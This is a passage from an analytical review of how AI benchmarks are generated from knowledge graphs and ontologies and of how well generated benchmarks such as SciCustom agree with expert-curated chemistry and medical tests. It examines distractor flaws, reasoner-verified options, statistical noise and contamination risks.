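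Under the published rule for distractors, an item can have more than one correct option when a condition has several correct treatments. The program collects every treatment linked to any condition in the child's age group and removes only the keyed answer. The 130 treatment items seem to be one for each link between a condition and a treatment, or about four treatments for each of the 31 conditions. With 84 treatments in the graph, about 11% of items on a condition with four treatments would have a second correct option. Removing all of the condition's own treatments from the pool would fix this.

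Another published item shows that a second option can be defensible even when the graph is accurate. The question is what a 21-month-old with convulsions most likely has, and the key is "Very Severe Disease". In the WHO guideline, convulsions are a general danger sign, which also leads to two of the distractors: "Severe Pneumonia or Very Severe Disease" in a child with a cough, and "Very Severe Febrile Disease" in a child with a fever. The key is the best choice if the child has neither a cough nor a fever, but the reader has to assume that.

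These are the average accuracies of the five models, in per cent:

| Question | Items | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | o4-mini | GPT-OSS-20B | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom to condition | 118 | 80.3 | 79.4 | 81.6 | 71.2 | 64.4 |
| Condition to symptom | 118 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 75.1 | 68.9 | 50.0 |
| Condition to treatment | 130 | 69.7 | 69.6 | 65.3 | 49.7 | 45.4 |
| Condition to severity | 37 | 56.0 | 53.9 | 58.0 | 51.8 | 47.6 |
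| Condition to follow-up | 29 | 60.0 | 51.4 | 57.5 | 42.9 | 41.4 |

All five models scored 10 to 22 points higher at recognising a condition from a symptom than at choosing its treatment. Lundin and colleagues conclude that models are better at recognising illness than at managing it. The gap's consistency makes it credible, but the distractor flaw could account for a few points of it, since a symptom is linked to only about 1.5 conditions on average. Without scores from health workers, it is also unclear whether the treatment items are harder for everyone.

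The follow-up results are much weaker evidence. Accuracy on one of the four follow-up templates ranged from 14% to 57% across the models, and Lundin and colleagues attribute such low scores to the wording. But the 29 follow-up items average about seven per template, and 14% and 57% correspond to one and four correct answers out of seven. If each template covered different conditions, those conditions could explain the scores just as well.

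The doctor who built the graph also reviewed all 432 items. The review would catch programming errors, but probably not the doctor's misreadings of the handbook. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that other clinicians still need to validate the graph.

### From an axiom to a question

None of these items requires a reasoner, because each restates a single recorded fact. Celebi (2026) argues in *The Hidden Problem with Evaluating LLMs* that tests should also cover conclusions that follow from several facts together, since a model may have memorised an answer it could not have derived. Suppose an ontology states that metformin is a biguanide, that biguanides are contraindicated in renal impairment, and that chronic kidney disease is a kind of renal impairment. A reasoner can then infer that metformin is contraindicated in chronic kidney disease.

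The logic is sound, but the conclusion is too broad because the second statement in the example omits how severe the kidney disease must be. Doctors routinely prescribe metformin to people with mild chronic kidney disease, and rule it out only when the kidneys work very poorly. A model that answered by the real prescribing rule would lose a point.

Vaidya, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Grounded, Reasoner-Verified Benchmarks for Evaluating LLM Reasoning in Scientific AI*, also use a reasoner to check the distractors. Their main example is the grain boundary. A metal consists of many small crystals, or grains, and a grain boundary is the surface where two crystals with different orientations meet. PMDco, an ontology of materials science, contains this axiom:

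GrainBoundary ⊑ =2 memberOf.(Crystal ⊓ ∃hasRelationalQuality.AngleOfMisalignment)

The symbol ⊑ means "is a kind of", ⊓ means "and", and ∃ means "some". Vaidya and colleagues interpret the axiom to mean that a grain boundary has exactly two members, each a crystal with some angle of misalignment.

The program collects axioms that describe a concept in this way. It skips axioms that only name a broader concept, because they would make the questions too easy. It also adds descriptions that a concept inherits from broader ones, but lets at most three concepts share an inherited description so that no common description dominates the test.

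Eight alteration rules each change one part of the description. Four replace a concept with a neighbouring, broader, narrower or disjoint one (two concepts are disjoint if nothing can be both). One raises or lowers a number by one. The other three change "exactly two" to "some", "at least two" to "some", and "some" to "exactly one".

**Checking.** The effect of a change depends on the rest of the sentence. If something has some crystal as a member, it also has some solid as a member. But something with exactly two crystals as members need not have exactly two solids, because it could have a third solid member that is not a crystal. The program therefore has a reasoner called HermiT check every altered description. HermiT works out whether every grain boundary must fit it, whether any grain boundary can fit it, and whether it is broader or narrower than the key. There are six possible outcomes:

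| Category | What the reasoner finds | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | No grain boundary can fit the description | Keeps it as a distractor |
| Non-entailed | A grain boundary may or may not fit it | Keeps it as a distractor |
| Weakening | Every grain boundary fits it, and it is broader than the key | Keeps it as a distractor |
| Incomparable | Every grain boundary fits it, but it is neither broader nor narrower than the key | Keeps it as a distractor |
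| Strengthening | Every grain boundary fits it, and it is narrower than the key | Discards it |
| Equivalent | It means the same as the key | Discards it |

A rule-based program called DeepOnto puts the formulas into rough English, and GPT-4.1 makes the sentences fluent. The reasoner does not check this step, and the grain-boundary example may contain a mistake. The relation is called "memberOf", which would normally mean that the boundary is a member of the crystals, but GPT-4.1 wrote that the boundary has crystals as members. If the relation's name is accurate, the sentence reverses it. The question is still answerable because all the options share the reversal.

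**Ranking.** The program prefers contradictions, then weakenings, then non-entailed descriptions, and puts incomparable ones last. Within each category, it prefers distractors whose wording is closest to the key, as measured by the similarity of their text vectors. This gave the following options:

| Option | Category | Similarity to the key |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two crystals with an angle of misalignment | Key | |
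| The same with a different number of crystals | Contradiction | 0.909 |
| Some crystal with an angle of misalignment | Weakening | 0.856 |
| Exactly two alloy crystals with an angle of misalignment | Non-entailed | 0.976 |

GPT-4.1 writes a question that mentions the concept but avoids the main words in the options. GPT-5.4 then scores the item from 1 to 5 on how faithfully the options express the formulas, how clear the question is, and how relevant it is to the field. The program keeps items with an average score of at least 3.

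The method produced 112 items from a teaching ontology about pizza, 2,491 from PMDco and 15,216 from the Disease Ontology, a large catalogue of human diseases. Accuracy ranged from 41.1%, for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on PMDco, to 76.8%, for GPT-5.6-sol on the pizza items. Vaidya and colleagues argue that the items are challenging and can distinguish between models because scores were well above the 25% expected from guessing.

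Some of that margin might come from the wording of the options. Each distractor changes one part of the key, so the key tends to share the most features with the other options. In the grain-boundary item, "exactly two" appears twice, while the other number and "some" each appear once. "Crystal" without "alloy" appears three times. Someone who combined the most common features would choose the key without knowing what a grain boundary is. This method fails when all three distractors change the same part, so its overall effect is uncertain. That effect could be measured by giving models only the options, as ChemExplain did in effect by removing the pictures.

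The items may also require little logical reasoning. The models never see the axioms. They are told to act as experts in the field and reply with a single letter, so they have to rely on what they already know about grain boundaries or diseases. Turning on the reasoning mode of Qwen-3.8-27B raised its score by 8.0 points on pizza, 5.7 on materials and 2.5 on diseases. The smaller gain on diseases would make sense if those items mainly tested knowledge.

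### What "verified as incorrect" means

Vaidya and colleagues describe every distractor as formally verified to be incorrect. Contradictions are incorrect in the ordinary sense if the axioms are right, but the reasoner has proved that weakenings and incomparable descriptions are true of the concept. For example, a grain boundary with exactly two crystals as members does have some crystal as a member.

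When a description is not entailed, the reasoner has proved only that the ontology does not settle whether it is true. Unlike a complete train timetable, an ontology does not imply that whatever it omits is false. In the pizza ontology, a Margherita has mozzarella and tomato and *only* those toppings, so a reasoner can prove that it has no ham. A disease ontology might state that a heart disease is located in some heart. Unless it also states that the disease is located *only* there, the reasoner cannot rule out the lungs, even if the ontology includes the fact that nothing is both a heart and a lung.

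The three ontologies differ greatly in how many distractors they can rule out:

| | Pizza | PMDco | Disease Ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 85 | 1,071 | 9,969 |
| Declarations that concepts are disjoint | 77 | 15 | 26 |
| Contradictions | 43.5% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Weakenings | 35.1% | 36.8% | 52.3% |
| Non-entailed | 20.2% | 61.4% | 45.7% |
| Incomparable | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The paper does not specify whether these are shares of all the candidates or only of the distractors in the finished items. The pizza figures suggest the latter, because the 112 finished items have 336 distractors, and the counts 146, 118, 68 and 4 add up to 336 and match all four percentages. If the shares are of all the candidates, the finished disease items probably contain even more weakenings, because the program prefers them to non-entailed descriptions.

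On the first reading, only about 870 of the 45,648 distractors in the disease items are contradictions. Even if these were grouped three to an item, no more than 2% of the items could have three distractors ruled out by the reasoner. In nearly all the others, at least one distractor is true or unproven.

The strongest defence of the weakenings is that the question asks for the best description. Vaidya and colleagues do not make this argument explicitly, but it fits their design, because their sample questions ask which option "best describes" a grain boundary and their program discards true descriptions that are more specific than the key. If "best" means the most specific true description, "some crystal" is a worse answer than "exactly two crystals", and most materials scientists would probably agree.

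This defence does not always work, though. The prompt for writing questions also allows them to end with "which of the following..." without the word "best", and a weakening of the key is then a second right answer. The word "best" also does not rule out an incomparable description, since neither it nor the key is more specific, but such descriptions are rare.

Asking for the best description can make a non-entailed distractor a better answer than the key. Suppose an ontology had an axiom that a heart disease is located in some heart. One of the eight rules would change "some heart" to "exactly one heart". HermiT would classify the result as non-entailed, because nothing in the ontology limits the number of hearts. But people have one heart, so the distractor is true and more specific than the key, which makes it the better answer by the standard that justifies the weakenings. If someone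 had added an axiom about the number of hearts, HermiT would have classified the same option as a strengthening and the program would have discarded it.

Many distractors that the ontology does not entail will still be wrong answers. For example, the ontology does not rule out "exactly two alloy crystals", but this is a bad general description because grain boundaries also occur in pure metals. Nobody has measured how often such distractors are true. Doctors could estimate this by judging a few hundred distractors from the disease items without seeing the answer key.

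The released format stores the category of every distractor, so users can also see which kind each model chooses. Choosing a contradiction is a clear error, choosing a weakening shows a preference for a vaguer statement, and choosing a non-entailed option may be correct. Vaidya and colleagues present the categories as a way to diagnose failures, but they report only total accuracy. If the strongest models' errors were mostly non-entailed options, the answer keys would be as suspect as the models.

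### The expert's ratings

As a preliminary check, a domain expert rated 20 of the materials items. The expert's ratings averaged 3.33 out of 5 and the model judge's averaged 4.0, and their ratings of the same item differed by 1.33 points on average. Vaidya and colleagues conclude that the two rate quality similarly in aggregate and that the model is a practical filter.

The figures give little reason for confidence in the filter. The expert's mean rating was only 0.67 points lower than the model's, but their ratings of each item differed by an average of 1.33 points, so the expert must have rated some items higher than the model did and others much lower. Similar averages therefore do not show that the filter can sort individual items. With a threshold of 3, a difference of 1.33 points is enough to change many decisions.

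The 20 items also came from the ontology with the highest model ratings. The disease items averaged only 2.27 for relevance, and the scoring guide describes a 2 as something most experts would find trivial or odd. They passed largely because their options matched the formulas closely, averaging 4.80 for faithfulness. Requiring a relevance score of at least 3, instead of a mean of 3, would probably have removed a large part of the benchmark.

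### Sibling and unrelated distractors in OntoURL

*OntoURL* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach. It has more than 57,000 questions from 40 ontologies, and most of the distractors come directly from other concepts. For a question about the definition of "calyx", the outer ring of a flower, the program gives priority to the definitions of its siblings, the other concepts directly under the same broader one. For questions about which class something belongs to, it often uses unrelated classes as distractors. HermiT supplies some of the correct answers but does not check the distractors.

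Vaidya and colleagues criticise this omission, and siblings can overlap. Suppose an ontology lists "aromatic compound" and "nitrogen compound" as siblings, and places pyridine only under the second. Pyridine is also aromatic, so using "aromatic compound" as a distractor would create a second right answer. A reasoner would not catch this either, because it cannot determine from the ontology whether pyridine is aromatic, and under the rules of Vaidya and colleagues the distractor would then stay.

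Unrelated distractors are more likely to be false, but they are often too easy to reject. One question asks for the broader class of "regulation of leukocyte differentiation". The correct answer is "regulation of hemopoiesis", and two of the distractors are malformations of the parathyroid gland and of part of the brain. A model can eliminate those two just by matching the words "regulation of" in the question and the correct answer.

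Correct inferences can also produce strange answer keys. In one question about Pajubá, a slang that originated among LGBT people in Brazil, the keyed answer is "multi-organism behavior". The other options include a set of pronouns and the leather subculture. Someone who knows what Pajubá is might still choose one of those, because hardly anyone would describe a slang by such a remote category.

Zhang and colleagues, however, have much stronger evidence from human reviewers than Vaidya and colleagues. Each of their experts reviewed 20% of the questions for every task. The experts rated more than 95% as grammatical and correct, with high agreement. This review probably protects users against wrong answer keys better than using a reasoner to check that an option is unproven.

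### Which ontologies can support questions

OntoURL has 9,151 questions about the definitions of concepts but only 375 about which things a property applies to, largely because many ontologies do not specify this for their properties. Multiple-choice questions can require even more of an ontology. The method used by Alkhuzaey and colleagues takes distractors from sibling classes that contain individual examples, such as kinds of planet with named planets in them. Of the three ontologies they compared, only the solar system one produced any multiple-choice items, and only eight. The geography ontology, though by far the largest, had no sibling classes, and the wildlife ontology had no individuals.

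Alkhuzaey and colleagues turned such observations into measures that a user can calculate before generating any questions. These include the number of populated sibling classes and the average depth of the hierarchy, which was 2.3 levels for the solar system ontology and 1.1 for the geography ontology. A deeper hierarchy supports questions about specific concepts such as gas giants as well as general ones such as planets. One expert's comments shaped the list of measures, and the researchers tested them only on the same three ontologies.

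These requirements depend on the method. Vaidya and colleagues need detailed descriptions of concepts but no individuals, so an ontology like the wildlife one could work for them if its descriptions were rich enough. Their program produced a finished item from 70% of the axioms it selected in the pizza ontology, 91% in the materials ontology and 80% in the disease ontology. Pizza had the lowest yield but by far the largest share of distractors that the reasoner could rule out.

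None of Alkhuzaey and colleagues' measures captures this last property. It would be useful to add the share of candidate distractors that a reasoner can prove false, which a program could estimate from a small sample. Ontology builders could raise this share by adding exact numbers and statements with "only", as in the Margherita example. In medicine such statements would often be wrong, because many diseases that start in one organ can spread to others.

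## Agreement with expert-curated benchmarks in chemistry and medicine

A test of SciCustom provides the most direct evidence that a generated benchmark can replace an expert-curated one. Gu and colleagues used SciCustom to build a second benchmark for each of eleven subjects that already had an expert-curated one, then compared how the two benchmarks ranked the same ten models.

The six chemistry subjects come from ChemBench, which *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) describes as 2,788 question-answer pairs testing knowledge, reasoning, calculation and intuition. The five health subjects come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. The models came from eight companies and ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025.

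Gu and colleagues also ranked the models in seven other ways. The table below gives the Spearman correlation with the expert ranking for four of them, which used the graduate-level science test GPQA-Diamond, the medical exam questions in MedQA, questions that GPT-5 wrote from the requirement alone, and questions that a vector search picked from SciCustom's corpus. The other three used IfBench, SimpleQA and the chemistry questions in MMLU-Pro.

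| Subject | Expert items | SciCustom | GPQA | MedQA | Written by GPT-5 | Vector search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical chemistry | 152 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.31 | −0.11 | −0.34 |
| Inorganic chemistry | 92 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.05 | −0.59 |
| Materials science | 84 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.39 |
| Organic chemistry | 429 | 0.89 | 0.72 | −0.21 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Physical chemistry | 165 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.24 | −0.73 |
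| Technical chemistry | 40 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.72 | −0.07 | −0.41 |
| Virology | 46 | 0.55 | −0.11 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Human aging | 86 | 0.49 | −0.10 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Medical genetics | 54 | 0.42 | −0.09 | 0.35 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| Anatomy | 79 | 0.62 | 0.48 | −0.19 | 0.11 | −0.32 |
| Nutrition | 179 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| **Mean** | | **0.66** | **0.24** | **0.32** | **0.15** | **−0.20** |

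SciCustom agreed best with the experts on ten of the eleven subjects. The exception was human aging, where MedQA did better.

Without ties, a Kendall's coefficient of τ means that two tests put (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs of models in the same order. SciCustom's τ averaged 0.51, so its benchmarks rank two models in the same order as the expert-curated benchmarks about 76% of the time. This share ranges from about 67% in medical genetics to 84% in organic chemistry. For GPQA it averages 57%, little better than the 50% expected by chance.

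SciCustom and the expert benchmark also ranked the same model first on eight of the eleven subjects. Picking one of the ten models at random would match the expert benchmark on about one subject. Recommending the same model every time is a stronger baseline, and it would do just as well as SciCustom if one model came first in most of the expert rankings. Gu and colleagues do not publish the ten models' scores or say how often the other tests found the best model, so it is hard to tell how much of the agreement is due to SciCustom. It would also help to know how much worse its choice was on the other three subjects, because a model that trails the best by one point on the expert benchmark is still a good choice.

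### What ten models can show

Checks of this kind have no standard procedure. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) call them benchmark agreement testing in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* Another version of their guide, *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, uses more than 40 benchmarks to show that choices researchers often overlook, such as how many models to rank, can change the result significantly. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites the group's advice to use at least ten models, because correlations from fewer depend heavily on which models are included.

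SciCustom's test just meets that minimum. If two rankings of *n* models are unrelated, their correlation varies around zero with a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 1), which is 0.27 for fifteen models and 0.33 for ten. A correlation based on ten models therefore has to reach about 0.65 (1.96 × 0.33) to be significant at the 5% level.

The generated and expert rankings correlate at 0.65 or higher in six of the eleven subjects: nutrition and all the chemistry subjects except materials science. The 0.65 threshold allows for both positive and negative correlations. Testing only for positive correlation lowers it to 0.56, which adds anatomy and leaves virology just short. If the generated rankings were unrelated to the expert ones, about 0.5 of the eleven subjects on average would reach 0.65 in either direction by chance. Six is far more than chance would explain if the subjects were independent,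 but they are not fully independent because the same ten models appear in all of them.

The correlations are very imprecise, even where they are significant. Using Fisher's transformation, a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.5 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.86 in analytical chemistry, and about −0.3 to 0.83 for the correlation of 0.42 in materials science. These intervals overlap too much to establish that SciCustom works better in analytical chemistry than in materials science, and the difference between the two results may be noise.

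These intervals treat the ten models as a sample from a larger population of models. Someone choosing only among these ten can ignore the uncertainty from sampling models, but not the uncertainty from the questions.

### Noise in both tests

The expert benchmarks are small too. Technical chemistry has only 40 items, and organic chemistry, the largest, has 429. If a model's long-run score is 70%, its score on 40 questions has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 40), or 7.2 percentage points, compared with 4.6 points on the 100 questions in a SciCustom benchmark.

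What matters for a ranking is the gap between two models. If they answer the same questions, give different results on a share *q* of them and are about equally good, the standard error of the gap is √(*q*/*n*). For two models that score about 70% and differ on 20% of the items, the errors in percentage points are:

| Items | One score | Gap, if each model had its own questions | Gap, on the same questions |
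|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2 | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| 429 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

The paired comparison helps, but 40 questions are still too few to reliably distinguish models with similar scores. Suppose that on 20% of the questions, or eight, one model is right and the other is wrong. If one model wins six of the eight, it leads by four questions, or ten percentage points, but two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) uses a paired test of this kind, McNemar's test, on its own chemistry benchmark. A rank correlation, however, treats every gap between scores as a real difference, no matter how small.

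Gaps between models' scores are often small. Runcie and colleagues note that on ChemBench as a whole, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 61% and its later reasoning model o1 scored 64%. On a 40-question test, a three-point difference is about one question. Such a test also has only nine possible scores from 60% to 80%, so if all ten models scored in that range, at least two would tie.

The true errors may be larger. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations of the same model often vary more than this simple formula predicts, especially when the model works as an agent.

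Noise in two tests also limits how well they can agree. Call a test's reliability the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between the models. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the standard relationship:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

Suppose the ten models' true scores have a standard deviation of 6 points (a variance of 36). On a test of 100 shared items, the noise in the gap between two models has a variance of about 20, or 10 for each model, so the reliability is 36/(36 + 10) = 0.78. On a 40-item test, the noise variance for each model is 25 and the reliability is 0.59. Even if both tests measured the same skill, their correlation would average √(0.78 × 0.59) = 0.68.

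This ceiling depends on how widely the models' abilities vary. The next table gives it for a generated test of 100 items:

| Standard deviation of the models' true scores | 40 expert items | 100 expert items | 429 expert items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| 6 points | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 10 points | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The formula strictly applies to correlations between scores and is only a rough guide for ranks. It also assumes that the errors in the two tests are unrelated. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which uses the same reasoning to compare model judges with human raters, warns that the limit holds only under such assumptions. The correlation from a single comparison of ten models can also exceed the ceiling by chance, because the ceiling is an average.

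The low correlations in the health subjects are therefore weaker evidence against the generated tests than they first appear. Medical genetics has 54 expert items, so a correlation of 0.42 could come from two tests of nearly the same ability applied to models of similar strength. The high correlation in technical chemistry is harder to explain. For an average of 0.86 with only 40 expert items, the standard deviation across models would have to exceed 10 points, even if the two tests measured an identical skill. Either the ten models vary a lot in technical chemistry or the result was partly due to chance. The ten models' scores, which Gu and colleagues must have, would show which explanation is right.

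Comparing how the models rank on two random halves of the 100 questions would also measure the reliability of a SciCustom benchmark. It would be better to have SciCustom build a second set of 100 questions for the same requirement and compare the rankings on the two sets. If two SciCustom virology tests correlated at only 0.6 with each other, a correlation of 0.55 with the expert test would be about as high as could be expected.

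### The lead over the other tests

Noise makes each correlation uncertain, but SciCustom had a higher correlation than GPQA, the GPT-5 questions and the vector search on all eleven subjects. All these tests were compared with the same expert rankings, so an unlucky set of 40 questions would tend to lower the correlations for all of them.

Two benchmarks can correlate simply because strong models do well on everything. The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, so SciCustom's mean of 0.66 would be unimpressive on its own. Among these ten models, however, two tests of general ability correlated negatively with the expert rankings. IfBench averaged −0.31 and SimpleQA −0.34, so what those two tests measure doesn't explain SciCustom's agreement with the experts' rankings.

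These figures are strangely low, though. SimpleQA's correlation was negative in all six chemistry subjects and reached −0.78 in materials science. The ten models may have been close enough in overall strength for their particular strengths to matter more. An older model such as GPT-4o could know many facts but be weaker at scientific reasoning, and so rank higher on SimpleQA than on the chemistry tests. The way a test was run may also have affected the results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared its own runs of 14 benchmarks with published ones. Four benchmarks gave very different rankings, with a mean correlation of 0.25, probably because the two teams prompted the models differently. That comparison covered only three models, but it illustrates how a low correlation can come from the answer format instead of the subject.

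Taken together, the alternatives' rankings looked almost unrelated to the expert rankings. Of their 77 correlations with the expert rankings, two were above 0.65 and four were below −0.65. Unrelated rankings would produce about four correlations that strong. One of the two positive ones was MedQA's 0.72 in technical chemistry. Chance is the simplest explanation, since there is no obvious reason for a medical exam to predict knowledge of reactors and process safety. SciCustom's 0.86 in the same subject is also somewhat suspect because it comes from the same 40 expert questions.

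SciCustom's advantage probably does not come from its multiple-choice format, because GPQA, MedQA and the GPT-5 questions are also multiple-choice and none of them came close to its average. Format could have explained the advantage, since Desai and colleagues found that among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept.

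Gu and colleagues attribute the GPT-5 questions' poor results to a lack of real scientific data, but their results suggest this is at most part of the reason. When they let GPT-5 search the whole corpus while writing, its mean correlation rose only from 0.15 to 0.17. The vector search used real questions from the same corpus and did worst of the three. The choice of questions evidently mattered more than access to real data.

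A more demanding comparison would test each generated benchmark against expert rankings in other subjects too. SciCustom is supposed to produce custom tests, so its virology benchmark should agree with the experts' virology ranking better than its anatomy or nutrition benchmark does. Otherwise a user could pick any SciCustom health test and get the same ranking of models. Pairing each of the eleven generated rankings with each of the eleven expert rankings gives 121 correlations, but the paper reports only the eleven for matching subjects. The other 110 could be calculated without testing the models again.

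Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that rankings from different areas of capability, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as well as rankings from the same area. If expert tests of such different abilities are so hard to tell apart, tests of organic and inorganic chemistry could easily be harder to distinguish. SciCustom might be a good measure of general chemistry ability, which would be useful but less than what was promised.

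The eleven subjects may also have influenced SciCustom's settings, including the use of ten knowledge units and 100 questions, and the wording of every requirement. The paper does not mention setting aside any subjects for a final test after these choices were made. If the team compared alternatives on the eleven subjects and kept what worked best, the reported agreement is somewhat higher than a user should expect on a new subject.

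### Two expert tests of materials science

Materials science was one of SciCustom's two weakest subjects, so Gu and colleagues ran the same models on MatSci-NLP, an expert-curated set of 9,466 classification questions based on experimental facts. The rankings from the two expert benchmarks, MatSci-NLP and ChemBench, correlated at only 0.31, less than SciCustom's 0.42.

With only ten models, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.31 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. The small number of models is a more likely explanation for the low correlation than the size of the tests. MatSci-NLP is large enough for its sampling noise to be negligible, and if the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 6 points, the 84 questions from ChemBench would still allow an average correlation of about 0.87. The tasks also differ, since one test involves sorting statements about materials into categories and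 the other involves answering exam questions about crystal defects. The question-format effect that Desai and colleagues found could account for some of the disagreement.

The disagreement between the expert tests is a reasonable defence of SciCustom's low score, but it also makes the high scores less convincing. Gu and colleagues looked for a second expert benchmark only in a subject where SciCustom had done badly. A second test of organic chemistry might also have disagreed with ChemBench, and the 0.89 would then mean that SciCustom had reproduced one team's view of the subject. Desai and colleagues avoid relying on any single benchmark because few, if any, have evidence of their own validity. They instead compare each benchmark with a group meant to measure the same thing.

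The paper also leaves out the third pairwise correlation, between SciCustom and MatSci-NLP. If it were high, SciCustom's materials benchmark would probably be measuring a real part of the field that ChemBench neglects. If SciCustom disagreed with both expert tests, its questions would be more likely to be at fault.

### Questions that appear in both tests

A correlation between two tests is evidence only if the tests are separate. If both contain the same question, a lucky guess raises both scores, so noise that should lower the correlation raises it instead. If a SciCustom test of technical chemistry shared ten questions with the expert benchmark, those questions would make up a quarter of the benchmark.

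The risk is greatest in the health subjects because their expert questions come from MMLU-Pro, which is also one of the nine sources of SciCustom's corpus. Gu and colleagues say they removed every item that overlapped with the expert benchmarks, but they do not explain how they detected overlap. The method matters because the same question can exist in several versions. MMLU-Pro took many of its questions from the original MMLU and increased the number of options from four to as many as ten. MultiMedQA, another of the corpus's sources, includes MMLU's questions on anatomy and medical genetics with the original four options. A search for identical text could remove the ten-option version and leave the four-option one.

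A looser search creates the opposite problem, flagging questions that are not copies. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the 350 chemistry calculations in *QCBench* with three other chemistry and science datasets, looking for matching phrases of at least four words. The program flagged 54.57% of the questions as possible copies at a low confidence threshold, and 0.29%, a single question, at a high one. Many of the matches were stock phrases such as "calculate the number of", and the highly similar cases the researchers examined were not really copies. A paper that reports removing overlaps may therefore have deleted anything from a few exact duplicates to half of a dataset.

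Leaked questions are unlikely to explain SciCustom's best results, which were in chemistry. ChemBench is not among the corpus's nine sources, yet the mean correlation was 0.74 in chemistry and only 0.57 in the health subjects. If the correlations came mainly from copied questions, they should have been higher in the health subjects. Some chemistry questions could still have reached both ChemBench and the corpus from the same textbook or website, so it would be worth searching for matches by meaning as well as wording. For the health subjects, a simpler safeguard would be to remove MMLU-Pro and MultiMedQA from the corpus and rebuild the five benchmarks. This would also remove the other MMLU-Pro health questions, which share the same style and similar sources and would remain in the corpus even after a perfect filter.

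### A voter among the ranked models

Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro help choose the questions by voting. Claude Opus 4.5 is also one of the ten ranked models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are not in the ranking under those names, but GPT-5-chat, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are, so four of the ten models come from the companies whose models vote. GPT-4o also prepared the training data for the tagger.

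The danger seems small at this stage, because the voters judge whether a topic or question is relevant and do not write the answer keys. Claude has one vote of three and no obvious way to favour questions that it will later answer correctly, except perhaps by more readily judging familiar material relevant. The model that writes the distractors could matter more, because it directly shapes every converted question, but Gu and colleagues do not name it.

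Even a substantial advantage for one model would hardly affect the correlation. Suppose a generated test matches an expert ranking of ten models except that it moves Claude from fourth place to first. Claude's rank changes by three and three other models each move down by one, so the squared differences sum to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12. Spearman's coefficient would still be 1 − (6 × 12)/(10 × 99) = 0.93, even though the test ranks the wrong model first.

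The bias could also make the test look better than it is. If Claude came first in most of the expert rankings, an unfair advantage for Claude would help SciCustom match the experts' first choice. An easy check would be to drop Claude from both rankings and recalculate the results for the other nine models. Repeating the selection with three voters from companies that have no model in the ranking would be more thorough.

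### The wording of the requirements

Someone has to write the short subject description that SciCustom uses to select questions. Ten of the eleven descriptions begin with a request for questions on a subject, followed by a general description of it. The physical chemistry description, for example, specifies reasoning about thermodynamics, kinetics and equilibrium, with an emphasis on trends instead of calculations.

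The description for organic chemistry, by contrast, sounds like an inventory of an existing test. It lists what "the organic chemistry benchmark" assesses: mechanism identification, product prediction, NMR signal prediction, the number of isomers, polymer chemistry, nomenclature conversion and organic reactivity. Anyone might include mechanisms and products, but few chemists asked to describe their subject would list isomer counting alongside reactivity.

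Several items on the list match what others report about ChemBench. Xie and colleagues found that most of its analytical chemistry questions ask for a number of hydrogen atoms based on data from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a technique that reveals the surroundings of atoms in a molecule. They also report that it includes polymer calculations. Runcie and colleagues report that it has ten questions on converting SMILES, a text notation for molecules, into standard chemical names, which is a kind of nomenclature conversion. Xie and colleagues mention counting isomers as a typical task in existing chemistry benchmarks, but they do not say that ChemBench includes it.

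If the researchers consulted ChemBench's tasks when they wrote this description, they gave SciCustom information that an ordinary user would not have. That would give organic chemistry an unfair advantage, and its correlation was the highest, at 0.89. But the description may not have made much difference. Organic chemistry also has by far the largest expert test, and so the least noise, and GPQA reached 0.72 there without any description. Analytical chemistry reached 0.86 with a description that specifies conceptual interpretation of many kinds of signals, although ChemBench's questions on the subject are mostly about one kind.

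Leaving out organic chemistry lowers SciCustom's mean correlation only from 0.66 to 0.64. A fairer test of organic chemistry would use several descriptions written by chemists who had never seen ChemBench. It would also show how much the ranking depends on the user's wording, which matters for every subject.

### Pericyclic reactions

All eleven subjects had an expert benchmark for comparison. Gu and colleagues then used SciCustom for its intended purpose, building a benchmark on pericyclic reactions, a topic for which they knew of no existing benchmark.

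One doctoral researcher in AI and chemistry rated the knowledge units and the keywords in the questions as strongly relevant, relevant or weakly relevant. The scale had no rating for irrelevant material. The paper illustrates the ratings with shaded examples but does not report how many units or keywords received each one. The highest-ranked units, such as "cyclization" and "ring compound", were among those the researcher considered most relevant.

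A question can match relevant keywords without being relevant, as the aspirin question did with "ring compound". An expert would have to read whole questions to judge whether they test an understanding of orbital symmetry or of the difference between heat and light.

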